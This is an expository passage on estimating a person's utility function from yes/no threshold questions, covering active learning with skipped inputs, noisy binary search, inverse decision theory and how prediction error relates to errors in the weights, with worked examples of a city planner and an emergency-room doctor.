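# Learning a Decision-Maker's Utility Function from Yes/No Answers: How Many Questions Are Needed and When to Skip an Input

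## What is the learner trying to find out, and what may it ask?

A utility function gives every option a number, higher for the options a person values more. Economists, decision analysts and computer scientists use these functions to predict what someone will choose, or to choose on that person's behalf. Asking people for the numbers directly works badly. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues observe in *Regret-based Utility Elicitation in Constraint-based Decision Problems* that people often struggle to give a value as a number and do better when they compare one thing with another. A question such as "is this worth at least 3?" is easier to answer, but it provides less information because the answer is only a yes or no.

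The number of yes/no answers needed to reconstruct the whole utility function depends a good deal on whether the learner can choose what to ask about. In *Active Learning for Contextual Search with Binary Feedback* (2021; published in *Management Science* in 2023), Chen, Liu and Wang studied a procedure that looks at many cases, asks about some and skips the rest. They proved that it needs far fewer answers than a procedure that must ask about every case.

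The learner, usually a computer program, asks questions to estimate the decision-maker's utility function. The decision-maker is the person who answers them. Chen and colleagues use "decision-maker" for the party that asks, so readers of their paper have to swap the terms.

### One input, one question

Cases arrive one at a time. Each is a list of numbers x, one number per feature, and the usual name for it is an input (or a context). It stays unlabelled until the decision-maker has answered a question about it. The learner reads the input and then either skips it, which brings in no answer, or picks a threshold b and asks whether the case is worth at least b. The decision-maker says yes when

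v(x) + ξ ≥ b,

where v is the utility function and ξ is random noise, with a new draw for each input. The learner never sees v(x), and it never sees the noisy value v(x) + ξ either.

The noise represents whatever makes a person judge similar cases differently, such as mood, haste, or an aspect of the case that the features leave out. Chen and colleagues assume that the noise is as likely to raise the value as to lower it. They also assume that its probability density never exceeds a fixed limit and, for noise of moderate size, stays above a positive minimum. They do not assume a specific formula for the noise, such as a bell curve.

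The learner may ask at most one question about each input, so it cannot narrow down an input's value by asking about 2, then 3, then 2.5. It has to combine answers about many different inputs, which requires an assumption about the shape of v. The standard assumption is that v is linear, so that v(x) = w·x − μ, the weighted sum of the features minus a constant μ (the intercept). With d features, the learner has to find d + 1 unknown numbers. Someone who cares about the second feature only when the first is high does not have a linear utility function, and no number of answers will make a linear estimate fit that person exactly.

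### A planner with two features

Suppose a city planner judges proposed projects on two features, say expected use and ease of upkeep, both measured from a typical project, so that 0 is ordinary and a negative number is below par. The planner's utility function is

v(x) = √2·x1 + √2·x2 + 2.5.

Both weights are √2, about 1.41, so the weight vector w has length 2. The intercept μ is −2.5. Projects are spread evenly over the unit disc, x1² + x2² ≤ 1, and the noise is equally likely to take any value in [−1, 1]. These are the two-feature settings from the simulations that Chen and colleagues ran. The planner is invented to give the numbers a meaning.

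Values on this disc run from 0.5 to 4.5, with 2.5 at the centre. A project at (0.6, 0.2) is worth about 3.63. If the learner asks whether it is worth at least 2.5, the planner always says yes, because noise lowers the value by at most 1. At a threshold of 3 the chance of a yes is 82 percent, and at 4 it is 32 percent.

Each threshold has a boundary, the set of inputs on which yes and no are equally likely. Here the boundary is a straight line. At b = 2.5 it passes through the centre of the disc and splits the projects in half. A higher threshold moves it toward the projects that score well on both features. At b = 4 it lies three quarters of the way from the centre to the edge, and only about one answer in nine is a yes.

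An input's margin is its distance from the boundary. At b = 2.5, 39 percent of projects have a margin above 0.5, and each of these gets the same answer regardless of the noise. A learner that already knew roughly where the boundary was would learn almost nothing by asking about them, which is the main intuition behind skipping.

(The example sits slightly outside the theory it illustrates. The theorem of Chen and colleagues requires noise whose density stays above zero out to 2 in either direction, and this noise stops at 1. The definitions do not depend on the difference.)

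### What the learner may choose

A passive learner gets an answer for every input it receives and does not adjust its thresholds based on earlier answers. It is like an analyst working with a survey that has already been completed.

An active learner with skipping uses previous answers to decide which of the arriving inputs to ask about. It may also adapt the threshold. It cannot request a particular input and has to wait until a suitable one arrives. Chen and colleagues chose this form of access because of cases like a radiotherapy trial, where the unknown function gives the right dose for a patient with profile x and the yes/no answer is whether a dose proved too high or too low. Volunteers arrive with their own profiles, and the laboratory can only admit them or turn them away. In a close variant, the learner has a large collection of inputs from the start and ranks them all before picking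 one. Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, calls this variant pool-based and finds it much more common in applied work.

A learner with composed queries (called membership queries in the older literature) makes up the input itself. On the planner's disc, it could ask about a project at (0.35, −0.35), exactly on the boundary for b = 2.5, without waiting for anyone to propose one. But a made-up input may mean nothing to the person who has to judge it. Settles describes a 1992 experiment by Baum and Lang in which a learner composed images of handwritten characters for people to classify. Many of the images were hybrids with no recognisable symbol.

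### Why answers and inputs have separate counts

A learner that skips inputs needs separate counts of the inputs it looks at and the answers it collects. Earlier theory treated drawing an input and getting its label as a single step. Cohn, Atlas and Ladner (1994) separated the two in *Improving Generalization with Active Learning*. They pointed out that if inputs are easy to obtain but hard to label, a learner can look through many and request only the labels it wants. Their example was speech, where recordings are plentiful but labelling them is slow. Settles reports that marking up a recording word by word can take ten times the recording's length, and marking up each speech sound can take 400 times its length.

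Labelling the roughly 15 million photographs in ImageNet took 48,940 paid annotators more than two years, according to *Interactive Machine Learning* (Zhu, 2023). Fewer questions can be asked when the answers concern a person's own values, because no one else can be hired to answer for that person. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) warns that fatigue limits the number of questions, and that few people would use a tool requiring an interview of several hours.

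So the main count is the number of answers. Researchers call the number of answers a learner needs to reach a given accuracy its sample complexity, and they report the number of inputs seen separately. The number of inputs still matters. Chen and colleagues say that skipping an input usually adds no cost, but they note that the supply of trial volunteers may be limited. Skipping also has some cost in their medical example, since the laboratory has to screen volunteers to learn their profiles before it can turn any away. It costs almost nothing for a program reading through a database of old project proposals.

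### What counts as success

A learner can be right about the answers or right about the utility function, and the two need separate measures.

One goal is to predict the answers at a fixed threshold b. A linear classifier predicts yes on one side of a straight line (a flat surface if there are more than two features) and no on the other. The best one predicts the noisy answers with the fewest mistakes. Because the noise pushes up and down equally often, the best classifier predicts yes exactly where v(x) ≥ b, so its line is the boundary. It still gets 15.6 percent of the planner's answers wrong at b = 2.5, and no rule based on the two features can do better.

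Penalizing a learner for those mistakes would be unfair, so the usual measure is excess error, which is the learned classifier's error rate on noisy answers minus the best classifier's. The disagreement rate is the share of inputs on which the two classifiers give different predictions. If the learner's line runs parallel to the true one but a tenth of the disc's radius off centre, the two classifiers disagree on 6.4 percent of projects, while the excess error is only about 0.6 of a percentage point. The excess error is smaller because the disputed projects lie close to the boundary, where the planner's answers are nearly coin flips and the worse prediction is wrong only slightly more often than the better one.

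The measure for the utility function itself, utility-estimation error, is stricter. It is the largest gap between the estimated and true values over all allowed inputs, including those that rarely arrive. For a linear function on the unit disc, it equals the length of the error in the weights plus the size of the error in the intercept. If a learner estimated the planner's utility function as 1.5·x1 + 1.4·x2 + 2.45, its utility-estimation error would be about 0.14, even though the estimate would be off by only 0.05 near the centre of the disc.

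No learner can guarantee a small error every time, because the inputs and the noise are random, and an unlucky run of answers can leave any method with a large error. The standard guarantee is therefore that the error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, at least 95 runs in 100 would, on average, end with an estimate within 0.1 of the truth for every project on the disc. Computer scientists call this probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, where δ sets the "probably" and ε sets the "approximately".

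Results in this field are usually growth rates. A method that needs O(1/ε²) answers needs at most some constant times 1/ε² once ε is small enough, and one that needs Ω(1/ε³) answers needs at least some constant times 1/ε³. Õ also omits logarithmic factors, and Chen and colleagues use it in their headline bound to omit the dependence on the number of features too. They give a rate of 1/ε² for a learner that may skip and 1/ε³ for a passive one, so halving ε multiplies the first by four and the second by eight. Because the constants are hidden, neither rate alone gives the number of questions a real planner would face.

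### Where the problem comes from

Decision analysts asked threshold questions long before anyone programmed a learner. The classic form is the standard gamble, which goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's work on expected utility in the 1940s. In a medical version given by Chajewska and colleagues, the interviewer asks whether a person living with a certain health condition would take a pill that cures it p percent of the time and otherwise causes a painless death. The interviewer varies p until the answer changes, and the value of p at that point gives the utility of the condition on a scale from the worst outcome to the best. People make the most errors near their switching point and the fewest far from it, and the noise term ξ produces the same pattern around the boundary.

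Boutilier and colleagues use bound queries, which come closer still to the question "is this worth at least b?". Each query asks whether one parameter of a person's utility function lies above a given value. A yes raises the lower limit on that parameter, and a no reduces the upper limit. They stopped asking once the worst possible loss from the recommended choice was small enough, a more modest aim than recovering the function. Chajewska and colleagues stopped on a similar test of expected loss. This is often enough, since someone choosing a car does not need an accurate value for every car on the market.

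The idea of skipping inputs comes from machine learning. Cohn and colleagues proposed asking about an input only if two classifiers that fit every answer so far would disagree on it. They assumed error-free answers, and the rule in its pure form needs that assumption because a single wrong answer can permanently eliminate the true classifier.

The threshold that changes from case to case comes from research on pricing. In contextual search, as described in *Contextual Search via Intrinsic Volumes* (Paes Leme and Schneider, 2018), an opponent picks a hidden vector and then presents inputs one at a time. For each input, the learner names a number, finds out whether it was too high or too low, and incurs a loss for the miss. For example, the learner could be a seller who quotes a price and sees only whether the customer buys. The goal is to keep the total loss small, and this problem is now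 largely settled. *Contextual Search and Bilateral Trade with a Trace-Square-Root Potential* (Cosson, Fusco and colleagues, 2026) limits the total loss to a constant times √d over any number of rounds. The previous best bound grew as d log d, and the new one matches the known lower bound up to a constant factor.

A learner can have a small total loss without learning the whole function. If the opponent shows the same input forever, the learner can estimate that input's value almost perfectly and learn nothing about the rest of the function. Chen and colleagues therefore changed the setting. Inputs arrive at random instead of from an opponent, the answers are noisy, the learner may skip inputs, and success means estimating v well everywhere.

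The newest reason for interest is AI alignment, which means making AI systems act in accordance with human values. To infer those values, developers commonly fit a utility function, called a reward model, to a large collection of human answers. They then train the system to score well on it. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, analyse the fitting step for linear functions, using answers about which of two options a person prefers. They hold the learner to the same ε and δ standard, and they treat predicting a person's answers and recovering the person's weights as separate goals because a learner can achieve one and fail at the other.

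## How many answers does it take to find a single trade-off?

The planner's utility function had three unknown numbers, two weights and an intercept. The smallest version of the problem has only one. Suppose an emergency-room doctor decides which patients to treat for a heart attack. Treating someone who is not having one is a false alarm, and sending home someone who is having one is a miss. The unknown number is how bad the doctor considers a false alarm compared with a miss.

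Inferring such costs from decisions is called inverse decision theory, because ordinary decision theory goes from costs to decisions. Kalatu Davies, Richard Swartz and others introduced it in the mid-2000s for doctors who choose treatments based on a few test results, but they did not work out how many decisions a learner must see. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) does, using the emergency-room doctor as its example.

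### Four costs and one number

The doctor's decision has four possible outcomes. Suppose that, in arbitrary units, the doctor puts a cost of 0 on sending home a patient who is not having a heart attack and 2 on treating that patient. For a patient who is having one, treatment costs 5 and sending the patient home costs 23. Only the differences affect the decision: a false alarm adds 2 and a miss adds 18. Doubling every cost would change no decision either, so all that matters is how the two differences compare. Laidlaw and Russell therefore describe the decision-maker by

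c = (extra cost of a false alarm) / (extra cost of a false alarm + extra cost of a miss),

which is 2/20 = 0.1 here. On this scale a false alarm costs c and a miss costs 1 − c, so this doctor regards a miss as nine times as bad.

Let q be the probability that a patient with a given record is having a heart attack. Treating the patient has an expected loss of c(1 − q), and sending the patient home has an expected loss of (1 − c)q. Treating is at least as good as sending the patient home when c(1 − q) ≤ (1 − c)q, which simplifies to q ≥ c. The best rule is therefore to treat when the probability is at least c, which for this doctor means a 10 percent chance or more.

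The difference between the two expected costs is q − c, which is a linear utility function with one feature q, a weight of 1 and an unknown intercept −c. An error of ε in c shifts the utility of every case by ε.

The learner needs q for every record, and Laidlaw and Russell assume that it has these probabilities and that the doctor uses the same ones. This is a strong assumption. If a doctor overestimated everyone's risk, the doctor would treat more patients, and the learner would infer a c that was too low when the error was in the doctor's beliefs.

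### Why obvious cases reveal nothing

If a test for heart attacks were perfect, q would always be 0 or 1. Doctors would then treat exactly the same patients whether c was 0.1 or 0.9, so a learner watching their decisions could not tell which value was correct. Laidlaw and Russell prove that in this case, for any estimation method, any number of decisions and any ε below 1/4, there is a value of c for which the estimate is off by at least ε at least half the time.

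The paper's example is a traveller who might carry a dangerous disease. Nobody would quarantine a traveller with a perfectly accurate negative test, so the learner can't infer anything about a person's values from that decision. People will disagree about whether to quarantine a traveller with some symptoms and no test result, because they weigh public health against freedom of movement differently. The learner can only find out about c from decisions that people with different values would make differently.

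### How many decisions an observer has to see

A passive learner watches decisions on patients as they come in. Each treated patient shows that c is no higher than that patient's q, and each patient sent home shows that c is higher. After m decisions, c lies somewhere between the highest q that the doctor sent home and the lowest q that the doctor treated. Laidlaw and Russell prove that any value in this gap is within ε of the truth, with probability at least 1 − δ, once

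m ≥ log(2/δ) / (p·ε).

The logarithm is natural, and p is the density of cases near c. More exactly, at least a share pε of cases must have a q within ε above c, and at least a share pε must have one within ε below c. If every probability from 0 to 1 is equally common, p is 1.

The proof uses the fact that the estimate is good enough if the learner has seen at least one case within ε above c (the upper band) and at least one within ε below (the lower band). A single case misses the upper band with probability at most 1 − pε, so m cases all miss it with probability at most (1 − pε)^m, which is no more than e^(−mpε). The bound on m makes this at most δ/2. The same holds for the lower band, so the total probability of missing either band is at most δ.

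With p = 1 and ε = δ = 0.05, the formula gives 73.8, so 74 decisions are enough. If borderline patients are ten times rarer, it gives 738. The theorem holds for any value the learner picks in the gap, including the worst one. A learner that picks the middle does better. With evenly spread probabilities, it needs only about 30 decisions, unless c is very close to 0 or 1. The number of decisions needed still grows as 1/ε.

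No method can improve on that rate. Laidlaw and Russell consider two doctors with c = 1/2 − ε and c = 1/2 + ε, in a hospital where most cases are obvious and the rest have a q close to 1/2. The two doctors behave identically until an uncertain case arrives. Any method that sees fewer than log(1/(2δ))/(8pε) decisions fails with probability above δ for at least one of them. This lower bound is six decisions in the example, which leaves a wide gap between it and the number proven to be enough.

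An error of 0.05 in c can also mean a large error in the trade-off. For a doctor with c = 0.1, the estimate could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.15. At 0.05, a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, while at 0.15 it is less than 6 times as bad.

### Doctors who do not decide optimally

A rushed doctor may look only at blood pressure and heart rate. A learner with this information can replace q with the probability of a heart attack given those two measurements alone. The doctor's decisions again switch at c, and the same bound holds, where p is now the density of the new probabilities near c.

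If the learner also has to find out which measurements the doctor uses, the number of decisions it needs to see can grow as 1/ε². Laidlaw and Russell show why with two explanations of a doctor's behaviour, in which the doctor uses the measurements differently. Their values of c are at least 2ε apart, but they lead to different decisions in only a share 20pε² of cases. With p = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, that is one case in 200, and the learner can't tell the explanations apart until it sees such a case. If the learner has to find out which of many measurements the doctor ignores, the number of decisions needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of measurements, provided that the doctor relies on few of them and some technical conditions hold.

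Laidlaw and Russell prove that no amount of data is guaranteed to identify c if we assume only that the doctor's decisions are close to optimal, meaning that their expected loss is nearly as low as possible. This assumption might seem more natural, but mistakes on cases near c add very little to the expected loss, so a doctor can switch at the wrong point and still be close to optimal.

### Asking instead of watching

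*Cooperative Inverse Decision Theory for Uncertain Preferences* (Robertson, Zhang and Koyejo, 2023) lets the learner choose the cases. It models the exchange as a game in which the learner and the decision-maker receive the same score, the negative of the distance between the learner's final estimate and c. In each round, the learner presents a case with a known q and the decision-maker says whether to act.

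If the answers contain no errors, the learner can use bisection. The learner starts out knowing only that c is between 0 and 1, and always asks about the middle of the remaining range. For the doctor whose c is 0.1, the questions go as follows.

| Question | Patient's q | Would the doctor treat? | What remains for c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | yes | 0 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | yes | 0 to 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.125 | yes | 0 to 0.125 |
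| 4 | 0.0625 | no | 0.0625 to 0.125 |

The midpoint of the last range is about 0.094, which is off by less than 0.01. Castro and Nowak note in *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning* that, in general, the error after n answers is at most 2^−(n+1), which is 0.031 after four answers. So four questions are certain to be enough for ε = 0.05, while 74 observed decisions give 95 percent confidence. For ε = 0.005, the figures are 7 questions and 738 decisions.

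Robertson and colleagues prove that if every value of c is equally likely at the start, honest answers from the decision-maker and bisection by the learner together give the best expected score for any number of questions. The main step is to find the question that leaves the shortest range on average. If c is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of length 1, a question at τ leaves a range of length τ with probability τ and one of length 1 − τ otherwise. The expected length is τ² + (1 − τ)², which is 0.58 at τ = 0.3 and reaches its minimum of 0.5 at τ = 0.5.

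No scheme can guarantee an estimate within 0.05 of the true value using only three questions. Three yes/no answers can come out in eight ways, so the learner can end up with at most eight different estimates. Each estimate is within 0.05 of the values in a stretch of length at most 0.1, so eight estimates cover at most 0.8 of the range from 0 to 1.

### Finding the case to ask about

The theorem also assumes that the learner can find a case with any probability it wants. A learner that has to wait for suitable patients can only get close to that probability. If all probabilities are equally common, it will look at about 50 patients on average before it finds one whose q is within 0.01 of the target, or about 200 patients for four questions. If cases near the target are ten times rarer, it will look at about 500 patients for one question. So when borderline cases are rare, a learner that skips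 has to see more inputs, whereas a passive learner needs more answers. If there are no borderline cases, skipping can't help, and the learner would have to compose one.

In their experiments, Robertson and colleagues used the closest matches in a fixed set of cases. One experiment took 569 breast-tumour records with 30 measurements each and simulated decision-makers who used some or all of the measurements. For decision-makers who used 15 measurements, the average error in c after 15 answers was 0.176 for passive observation and 0.063 for the learner that chose its cases. After 30 answers, the errors were 0.174 and 0.046. The passive learner hardly improved between 15 and 30 answers, as one would expect if few of the tumours were borderline. None of the experiments had human subjects, so they show only that the method copes with the kinds of error Robertson and colleagues programmed in.

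Laidlaw and Russell give a reason to watch real decisions, even if learning from them is slower. Psychologists have found that people judge risks differently when they read a description than when they learn from experience, so answers to an interviewer may not match what the same person does at work. Robertson and colleagues reduce this problem by asking for a decision on a concrete case instead of a comparison between abstract error rates, but an answer about a case on a screen still has no consequences for a patient.

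### When some answers are wrong

One wrong answer makes ordinary bisection fail, because the learner permanently discards the half of the range that contains c. In probabilistic bisection, which Michael Horstein devised in 1963 for communication over noisy channels, the learner instead keeps a probability density over all values of c and shifts weight toward the side that each answer indicates.

Suppose each answer is right with probability 0.75. The density starts at 1 everywhere, and the learner first asks about a case at the median, q = 0.5. The doctor would treat, which suggests that c is 0.5 or lower. The learner multiplies the density below 0.5 by 2 × 0.75 = 1.5 and the density above it by 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. The new median is 1/3, so the next question is about a patient with q = 1/3. If the doctor would send this patient home, the learner multiplies the density below 1/3 by 0.5 and the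 density above it by 1.5. The density is then 0.75 below 1/3, 2.25 between 1/3 and 1/2, and 0.75 above 1/2. The median moves up to 0.44, and the learner asks its third question there. The final estimate is the median after the last answer.

This procedure works very well in practice, but Castro and Nowak found it hard to analyse, so they rely on a variant by Burnashev and Zigangirov that asks only about points on a grid. If every answer is right with probability at least 1/2 + h, the variant's average error after n answers is at most √2·exp(−nh²/2). With h = 0.25, this bound halves every 22 answers or so, whereas the bound for error-free bisection halves with each answer. The variant's bound is probably pessimistic. An answer that is wrong a quarter of the time carries about 0.19 bits of Shannon information, so errors at this rate should multiply the number of questions by at least about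 five. Either way, each halving of the error takes a fixed number of extra answers, so the number needed still grows only as log(1/ε).

### When answers near the threshold are coin flips

People do not err at a constant rate, though. As with the standard gamble, they make most of their mistakes near the switching point. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) gives the toxicology example of searching for the dose that kills half of a population. Tests at very high or very low doses have predictable outcomes, but a test near that dose is about equally likely to come out either way.

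In the planner example too, the chance of a yes is 1/2 at the boundary. It rises roughly in proportion to how far the value lies above the threshold, because the noise ξ has positive density near zero. The same holds for a doctor who treats when q − c + ξ ≥ 0, or equivalently, one whose c varies randomly from patient to patient.

Suppose two doctors have thresholds ε apart, say 0.50 and 0.55, and near each doctor's threshold the chance of treatment rises by one percentage point for every 0.01 increase in q. For a patient halfway between the thresholds, the first doctor says yes 52.5 percent of the time and the second 47.5 percent. The learner does not know the exact shape of the noise, so it cannot rule out that the doctors answer with identical probabilities outside a band about ε wide. It can therefore rely only on answers from inside the band to distinguish them.

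Each of those answers is worth little. The chances of a yes differ by about ε, and the random error in an observed frequency shrinks only as 1/√n, so it takes on the order of 1/ε² answers to detect the difference. Put another way, one answer in the band carries an amount of information proportional to ε². Castro and Nowak, in *Upper and Lower Error Bounds for Active Learning*, use this count to compare the two kinds of learner:

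- A passive learner's n answers are spread over the whole range, so only about nε of them fall in the band. Their total information is about nε · ε² = nε³. This has to reach a fixed level, so n grows as 1/ε³.
- An active learner that has located the band can put nearly all its n answers there. Their total information is about nε², so n grows as 1/ε².

In the example, telling the two doctors apart with 95 percent reliability takes about 1,080 answers from the middle of the band. A passive learner needs about 21,600, because only one patient in 20 falls in the band when probabilities are evenly spread. The error-free case takes only 4 questions, or 74 decisions for a passive learner. Halving the distance between the thresholds raises the 1,080 to about 4,300 and the 21,600 to about 173,000.

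Asking about a patient with q = 0.9 would get a much more predictable answer, but both doctors would give the same one, so it wouldn't help tell them apart. This is why it makes sense to ask questions where the answers are least reliable.

The passive learner's count assumes that the shape of the noise is unknown. If, for instance, the chance of a yes were known to follow a particular curve, with only the curve's position unknown, answers far from the threshold would also help to locate it. Under standard conditions, the passive count would then also grow as 1/ε², and choosing the questions would improve only the constant. Chen and colleagues assume no such curve in their setting with many features, and their two rates have the same exponents as the ones derived here.

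### Checking the count against proven rates

Castro and Nowak's main results are minimax rates for excess error, meaning the best rates any method can guarantee in the worst case the assumptions allow. When the chance of a yes passes through 1/2 in a straight line, excess error after n answers falls as n^(−2/3) for passive learners and, up to logarithmic factors, as 1/n for active ones. In their 1,000 simulated searches with this kind of noise, errors fell at the predicted rates, and the active learner had the smaller error at every number of answers.

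These figures agree with the information count. If the estimated threshold is off by ε, the predictions are wrong on a band of width ε, where the correct prediction is only slightly better than a coin flip, so the excess error is proportional to ε². If the excess error falls as 1/n, ε falls as n^(−1/2), and if it falls as n^(−2/3), ε falls as n^(−1/3). *An Analysis of Active Learning With Uniform Feature Noise* (Ramdas, Póczos and colleagues, 2014) states the rates as errors in the threshold. Solving these rates for n gives the number of answers needed for an error of ε, up to constants and, in the last row, logarithmic factors.

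| How often answers are wrong | Passive learner | Learner that chooses its cases |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1/ε | log(1/ε) |
| Equally often everywhere, less than half the time | 1/ε | log(1/ε) |
| More often near the threshold, reaching half at the threshold | 1/ε³ | 1/ε² |

The proof that the grid method reaches the active rate fails if a grid point lies almost exactly on the threshold, because the answers there are as random as coin flips. To fix this, Castro and Nowak run the search on three slightly shifted grids, with a third of the questions each, and accept a location on which two of the searches agree. They concede that this wastes answers. Their methods also require the learner to know in advance how quickly the answers become reliable away from the threshold.

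Ramdas and Singh (2013), in *Algorithmic Connections Between Active Learning and Stochastic Convex Optimization*, removed that requirement. Their learner divides its questions into equal batches. In each batch, it asks about points chosen at random from the current range and estimates the threshold as a passive learner would, then halves the range around that estimate. It reaches the same rate, up to logarithmic factors, without knowing anything about the noise near the threshold.

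Robertson and colleagues handle unreliable answers by voting. The learner asks about many cases with nearly the same q until one side has a clear lead, and only then updates its density. Their rule requires a lead of 38 after 100 answers (69 to 31) to limit the risk of a wrong verdict to 5 percent. Votes take much longer when q is near c. In theory, the total number of answers can come arbitrarily close to the 1/ε² rate.

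Answers can also stay close to coin flips over a wider stretch around the threshold. Castro and Nowak model this with an exponent κ: the chance of a yes differs from 1/2 by an amount proportional to the distance from the threshold raised to the power κ − 1. The straight-line case is κ = 2. The number of answers grows as 1/ε^(2κ−1) for a passive learner and 1/ε^(2κ−2) for an active one. The active learner always needs fewer answers by a factor of 1/ε, because it avoids the questions outside the band that a passive learner would ask. But if the decision-maker is nearly indifferent over a broad range of cases, even an active learner needs a very large number of answers. At κ = 3, the counts grow as 1/ε⁵ for the passive learner and 1/ε⁴ for the active one.

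## If a model predicts the answers well, how well does it know the utility function?

When the only unknown was a threshold, an error of ε in it led to an excess error proportional to ε². The same relationship holds with several features, so predictive accuracy is a poor way to judge an estimated utility function. A classifier's error rate can be within a few hundredths of a percentage point of the best possible while its weights are still noticeably wrong.

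### One tilted line, three errors

When b = 2.5, the planner's boundary runs through the centre of the disc. If the learner has the right intercept and the right length for the weight vector, but the vector's direction is off by an angle θ, the learner's boundary also runs through the centre, tilted by θ. The two classifiers disagree only in the two opposite wedges between these lines. The wedges cover an angle of 2θ out of 2π, so the disagreement rate is θ/π. This holds for any number of features if inputs are equally likely to lie in every direction from the centre, because disagreement depends only on an input's projection onto the plane containing the two weight vectors.

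A wrong prediction inside a wedge costs little. For a project at distance s from the boundary, the planner gives the more likely answer with probability 1/2 + s (for s up to 1/2), so predicting the other answer raises the chance of a mistake by 2s. Projects lie 2/3 from the centre on average, and those in a wedge lie on average halfway across it, at an angle of θ/2 from the true boundary. Their average distance from the boundary is therefore about θ/3, and the average cost of a wrong prediction is 2θ/3. Multiplying this by the share of projects in the wedges gives

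excess error ≈ (2θ/3) · (θ/π) = 2θ²/(3π).

The utility-estimation error grows in proportion to θ. When a vector of length 2 turns by a small angle θ, its tip moves by about 2θ, and the estimated value is off by that much for some projects at the edge of the disc.

| Angle θ | Disagreement rate | Excess error | Utility-estimation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.314 (18°) | 10% | 2.1% | 0.63 |
| 0.0314 (1.8°) | 1% | 0.02% | 0.06 |
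| 0.00314 (0.18°) | 0.1% | 0.0002% | 0.006 |

With a tilt of 1.8 degrees, the two classifiers disagree on 100 projects out of 10,000. The learned classifier makes about two more mistakes than the best classifier, which makes about 1,560. An ordinary accuracy test would not detect this difference. Even if the tester had the best classifier to compare against, the difference would reach two standard errors only after about 900,000 new answers. Only the 1 percent of projects on which the classifiers disagree affect the comparison, so a tester who could skip the others would need about 9,200 answers.

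An angle of about ε gives a disagreement rate of about ε/π and an excess error of order ε². The two quantities are easy to confuse. In a remark on passive learning, Chen and colleagues write that the disagreement rate is about ε², but their argument works if disagreement is replaced with excess error.

### From excess error back to the weights

A learner needs the conversion in the other direction. Given an excess error of e, how wrong can the direction and the intercept be? Suppose the planner's boundary at b = 2.5 is off by a small tilt θ and a small sideways shift t. Then

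e ≈ (2t² + (2/3)θ²)/π.

Neither term can be negative, so a shift cannot cancel the effect of a tilt. If e is small, both errors must be small, with θ at most about 2.2√e and t at most about 1.3√e.

Chen and colleagues prove a square-root relation of this kind in their Lemmas 5 and 6, for any number of features and without assuming a formula for the noise. Lemma 5 covers the direction. Sliding a tilted line sideways shrinks one wedge but enlarges the other, so the disagreement region always has at least some minimum size. Because the noise has positive density near zero, the answers become more predictable with distance from the boundary, at or above some minimum rate. The region therefore adds at least a constant times θ² to the excess error, so θ is at most a constant times √e.

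Lemma 6 bounds the shift in the intercept. A shift of t by itself adds an amount proportional to t² to the excess error. Because Lemma 5 limits the tilt, the tilt can offset only a small part of that increase. A shift much larger than √e would therefore push the excess error above e.

The constants are very loose. With two features, Lemma 5 bounds the tangent of the angle by 23√e, about ten times the exact figure for the planner, and the constant in Lemma 6 is over 6,000. In the proof of Lemma 5, Chen and colleagues integrate over a small rectangle but mistakenly leave out its width, which shrinks as 1/√d. For evenly spread inputs, the corrected constant grows as the fourth root of the number of features, but the dependence on √e stays the same.

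Both lemmas also require a boundary near the centre of the inputs. Suppose the learner asks only at b = 4.3, where 1.9 percent of projects lie beyond the boundary. A classifier that always predicts no has an excess error of 0.15 percent but provides no information about the weights. At b = 2.5, the same excess error would determine the direction to within 5 degrees.

Going from utilities to predictions is much easier. If an estimate is within ε of the true value for every input, its predictions can differ from the best ones only where the value lies within ε of the threshold, and these differences add little error. For the planner, a utility-estimation error of 0.1 keeps the excess error below 0.2 percent at every threshold.

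### Why one threshold leaves the scale unknown

A classifier shows which side of the boundary an input is on, and multiplying the weights and the intercept by the same positive number leaves the boundary where it was. Compare the planner with a colleague whose utility function is

v(x) = 5√2·x1 + 5√2·x2 + 2.5

and whose noise is five times as wide. At b = 2.5, the two give every answer with exactly the same probability. A learner that asks only at this threshold can never tell them apart, however many answers it collects.

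A change of threshold separates them. When b rises by 0.2, the planner's boundary moves by 0.1 and the colleague's by only 0.02. Chen and colleagues therefore fit classifiers at two thresholds, b1 and b2, using an active-learning algorithm that a later section describes. They rescale each weight vector to length 1 and divide the intercept by the same factor, which gives the normalised intercepts β1 and β2. These are the signed distances of the two boundaries from the centre. The length of the original weight vector, or the scale, is then

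(b2 − b1)/(β2 − β1).

With thresholds of 2.3 and 2.7, the planner's normalised intercepts are −0.1 and 0.1, so the scale is 0.4/0.2 = 2. The utility function's intercept is therefore μ = 2 · (−0.1) − 2.3 = −2.5.

Dividing by a small difference magnifies errors. If the learner places each boundary 0.005 too far out, it gets normalised intercepts of −0.105 and 0.105 and a scale of 0.4/0.21, or about 1.90. Both classifiers still predict very well, and each disagrees with the best one on about 0.3 percent of projects and has an excess error of 0.0016 percent. But the utility-estimation error is about 0.095, which is larger than the error from the 1.8-degree tilt. If the city approved every project with an estimated value of at least 4, it would approve 5.7 percent of projects instead of 7.2 percent, turning down about one in five that deserve approval.

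The same boundary errors would distort the estimated scale more with thresholds of 2.45 and 2.55, giving an estimate of 1.67. With thresholds of 1.5 and 3.5, the estimate would be 1.98. So a learner should not set its two thresholds close together. It should not set them too far apart either, because fewer inputs lie near a boundary toward the edge of the disc, so the boundary can be further out of place for the same excess error.

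In their proof, Chen and colleagues use thresholds a distance of order 1/√d apart. Dividing intercept errors of order √e by this gap gives a scale error of order √(d·e). To keep the scale error below ε, the learner needs an excess error e of order ε²/d, and they make it smaller still by a squared logarithm. In their simulations, they allowed thresholds up to 0.5 apart, whereas the theorem's setting would allow at most 0.1 for two features.

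So when the number of features is fixed, rates for excess error convert into rates for ε as they did for a single threshold, up to logarithmic factors.

### Perfect predictions, unknown weights

The conversion depends on having inputs near the boundary. Ge and colleagues show what can happen without them when the questions are pairwise comparisons. In their setting, every feature lies between 0 and 1, and the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. They measure error both as a disagreement rate (the share of pairs that the estimated and true utility functions rank differently) and as the squared distance between the estimated and true weights.

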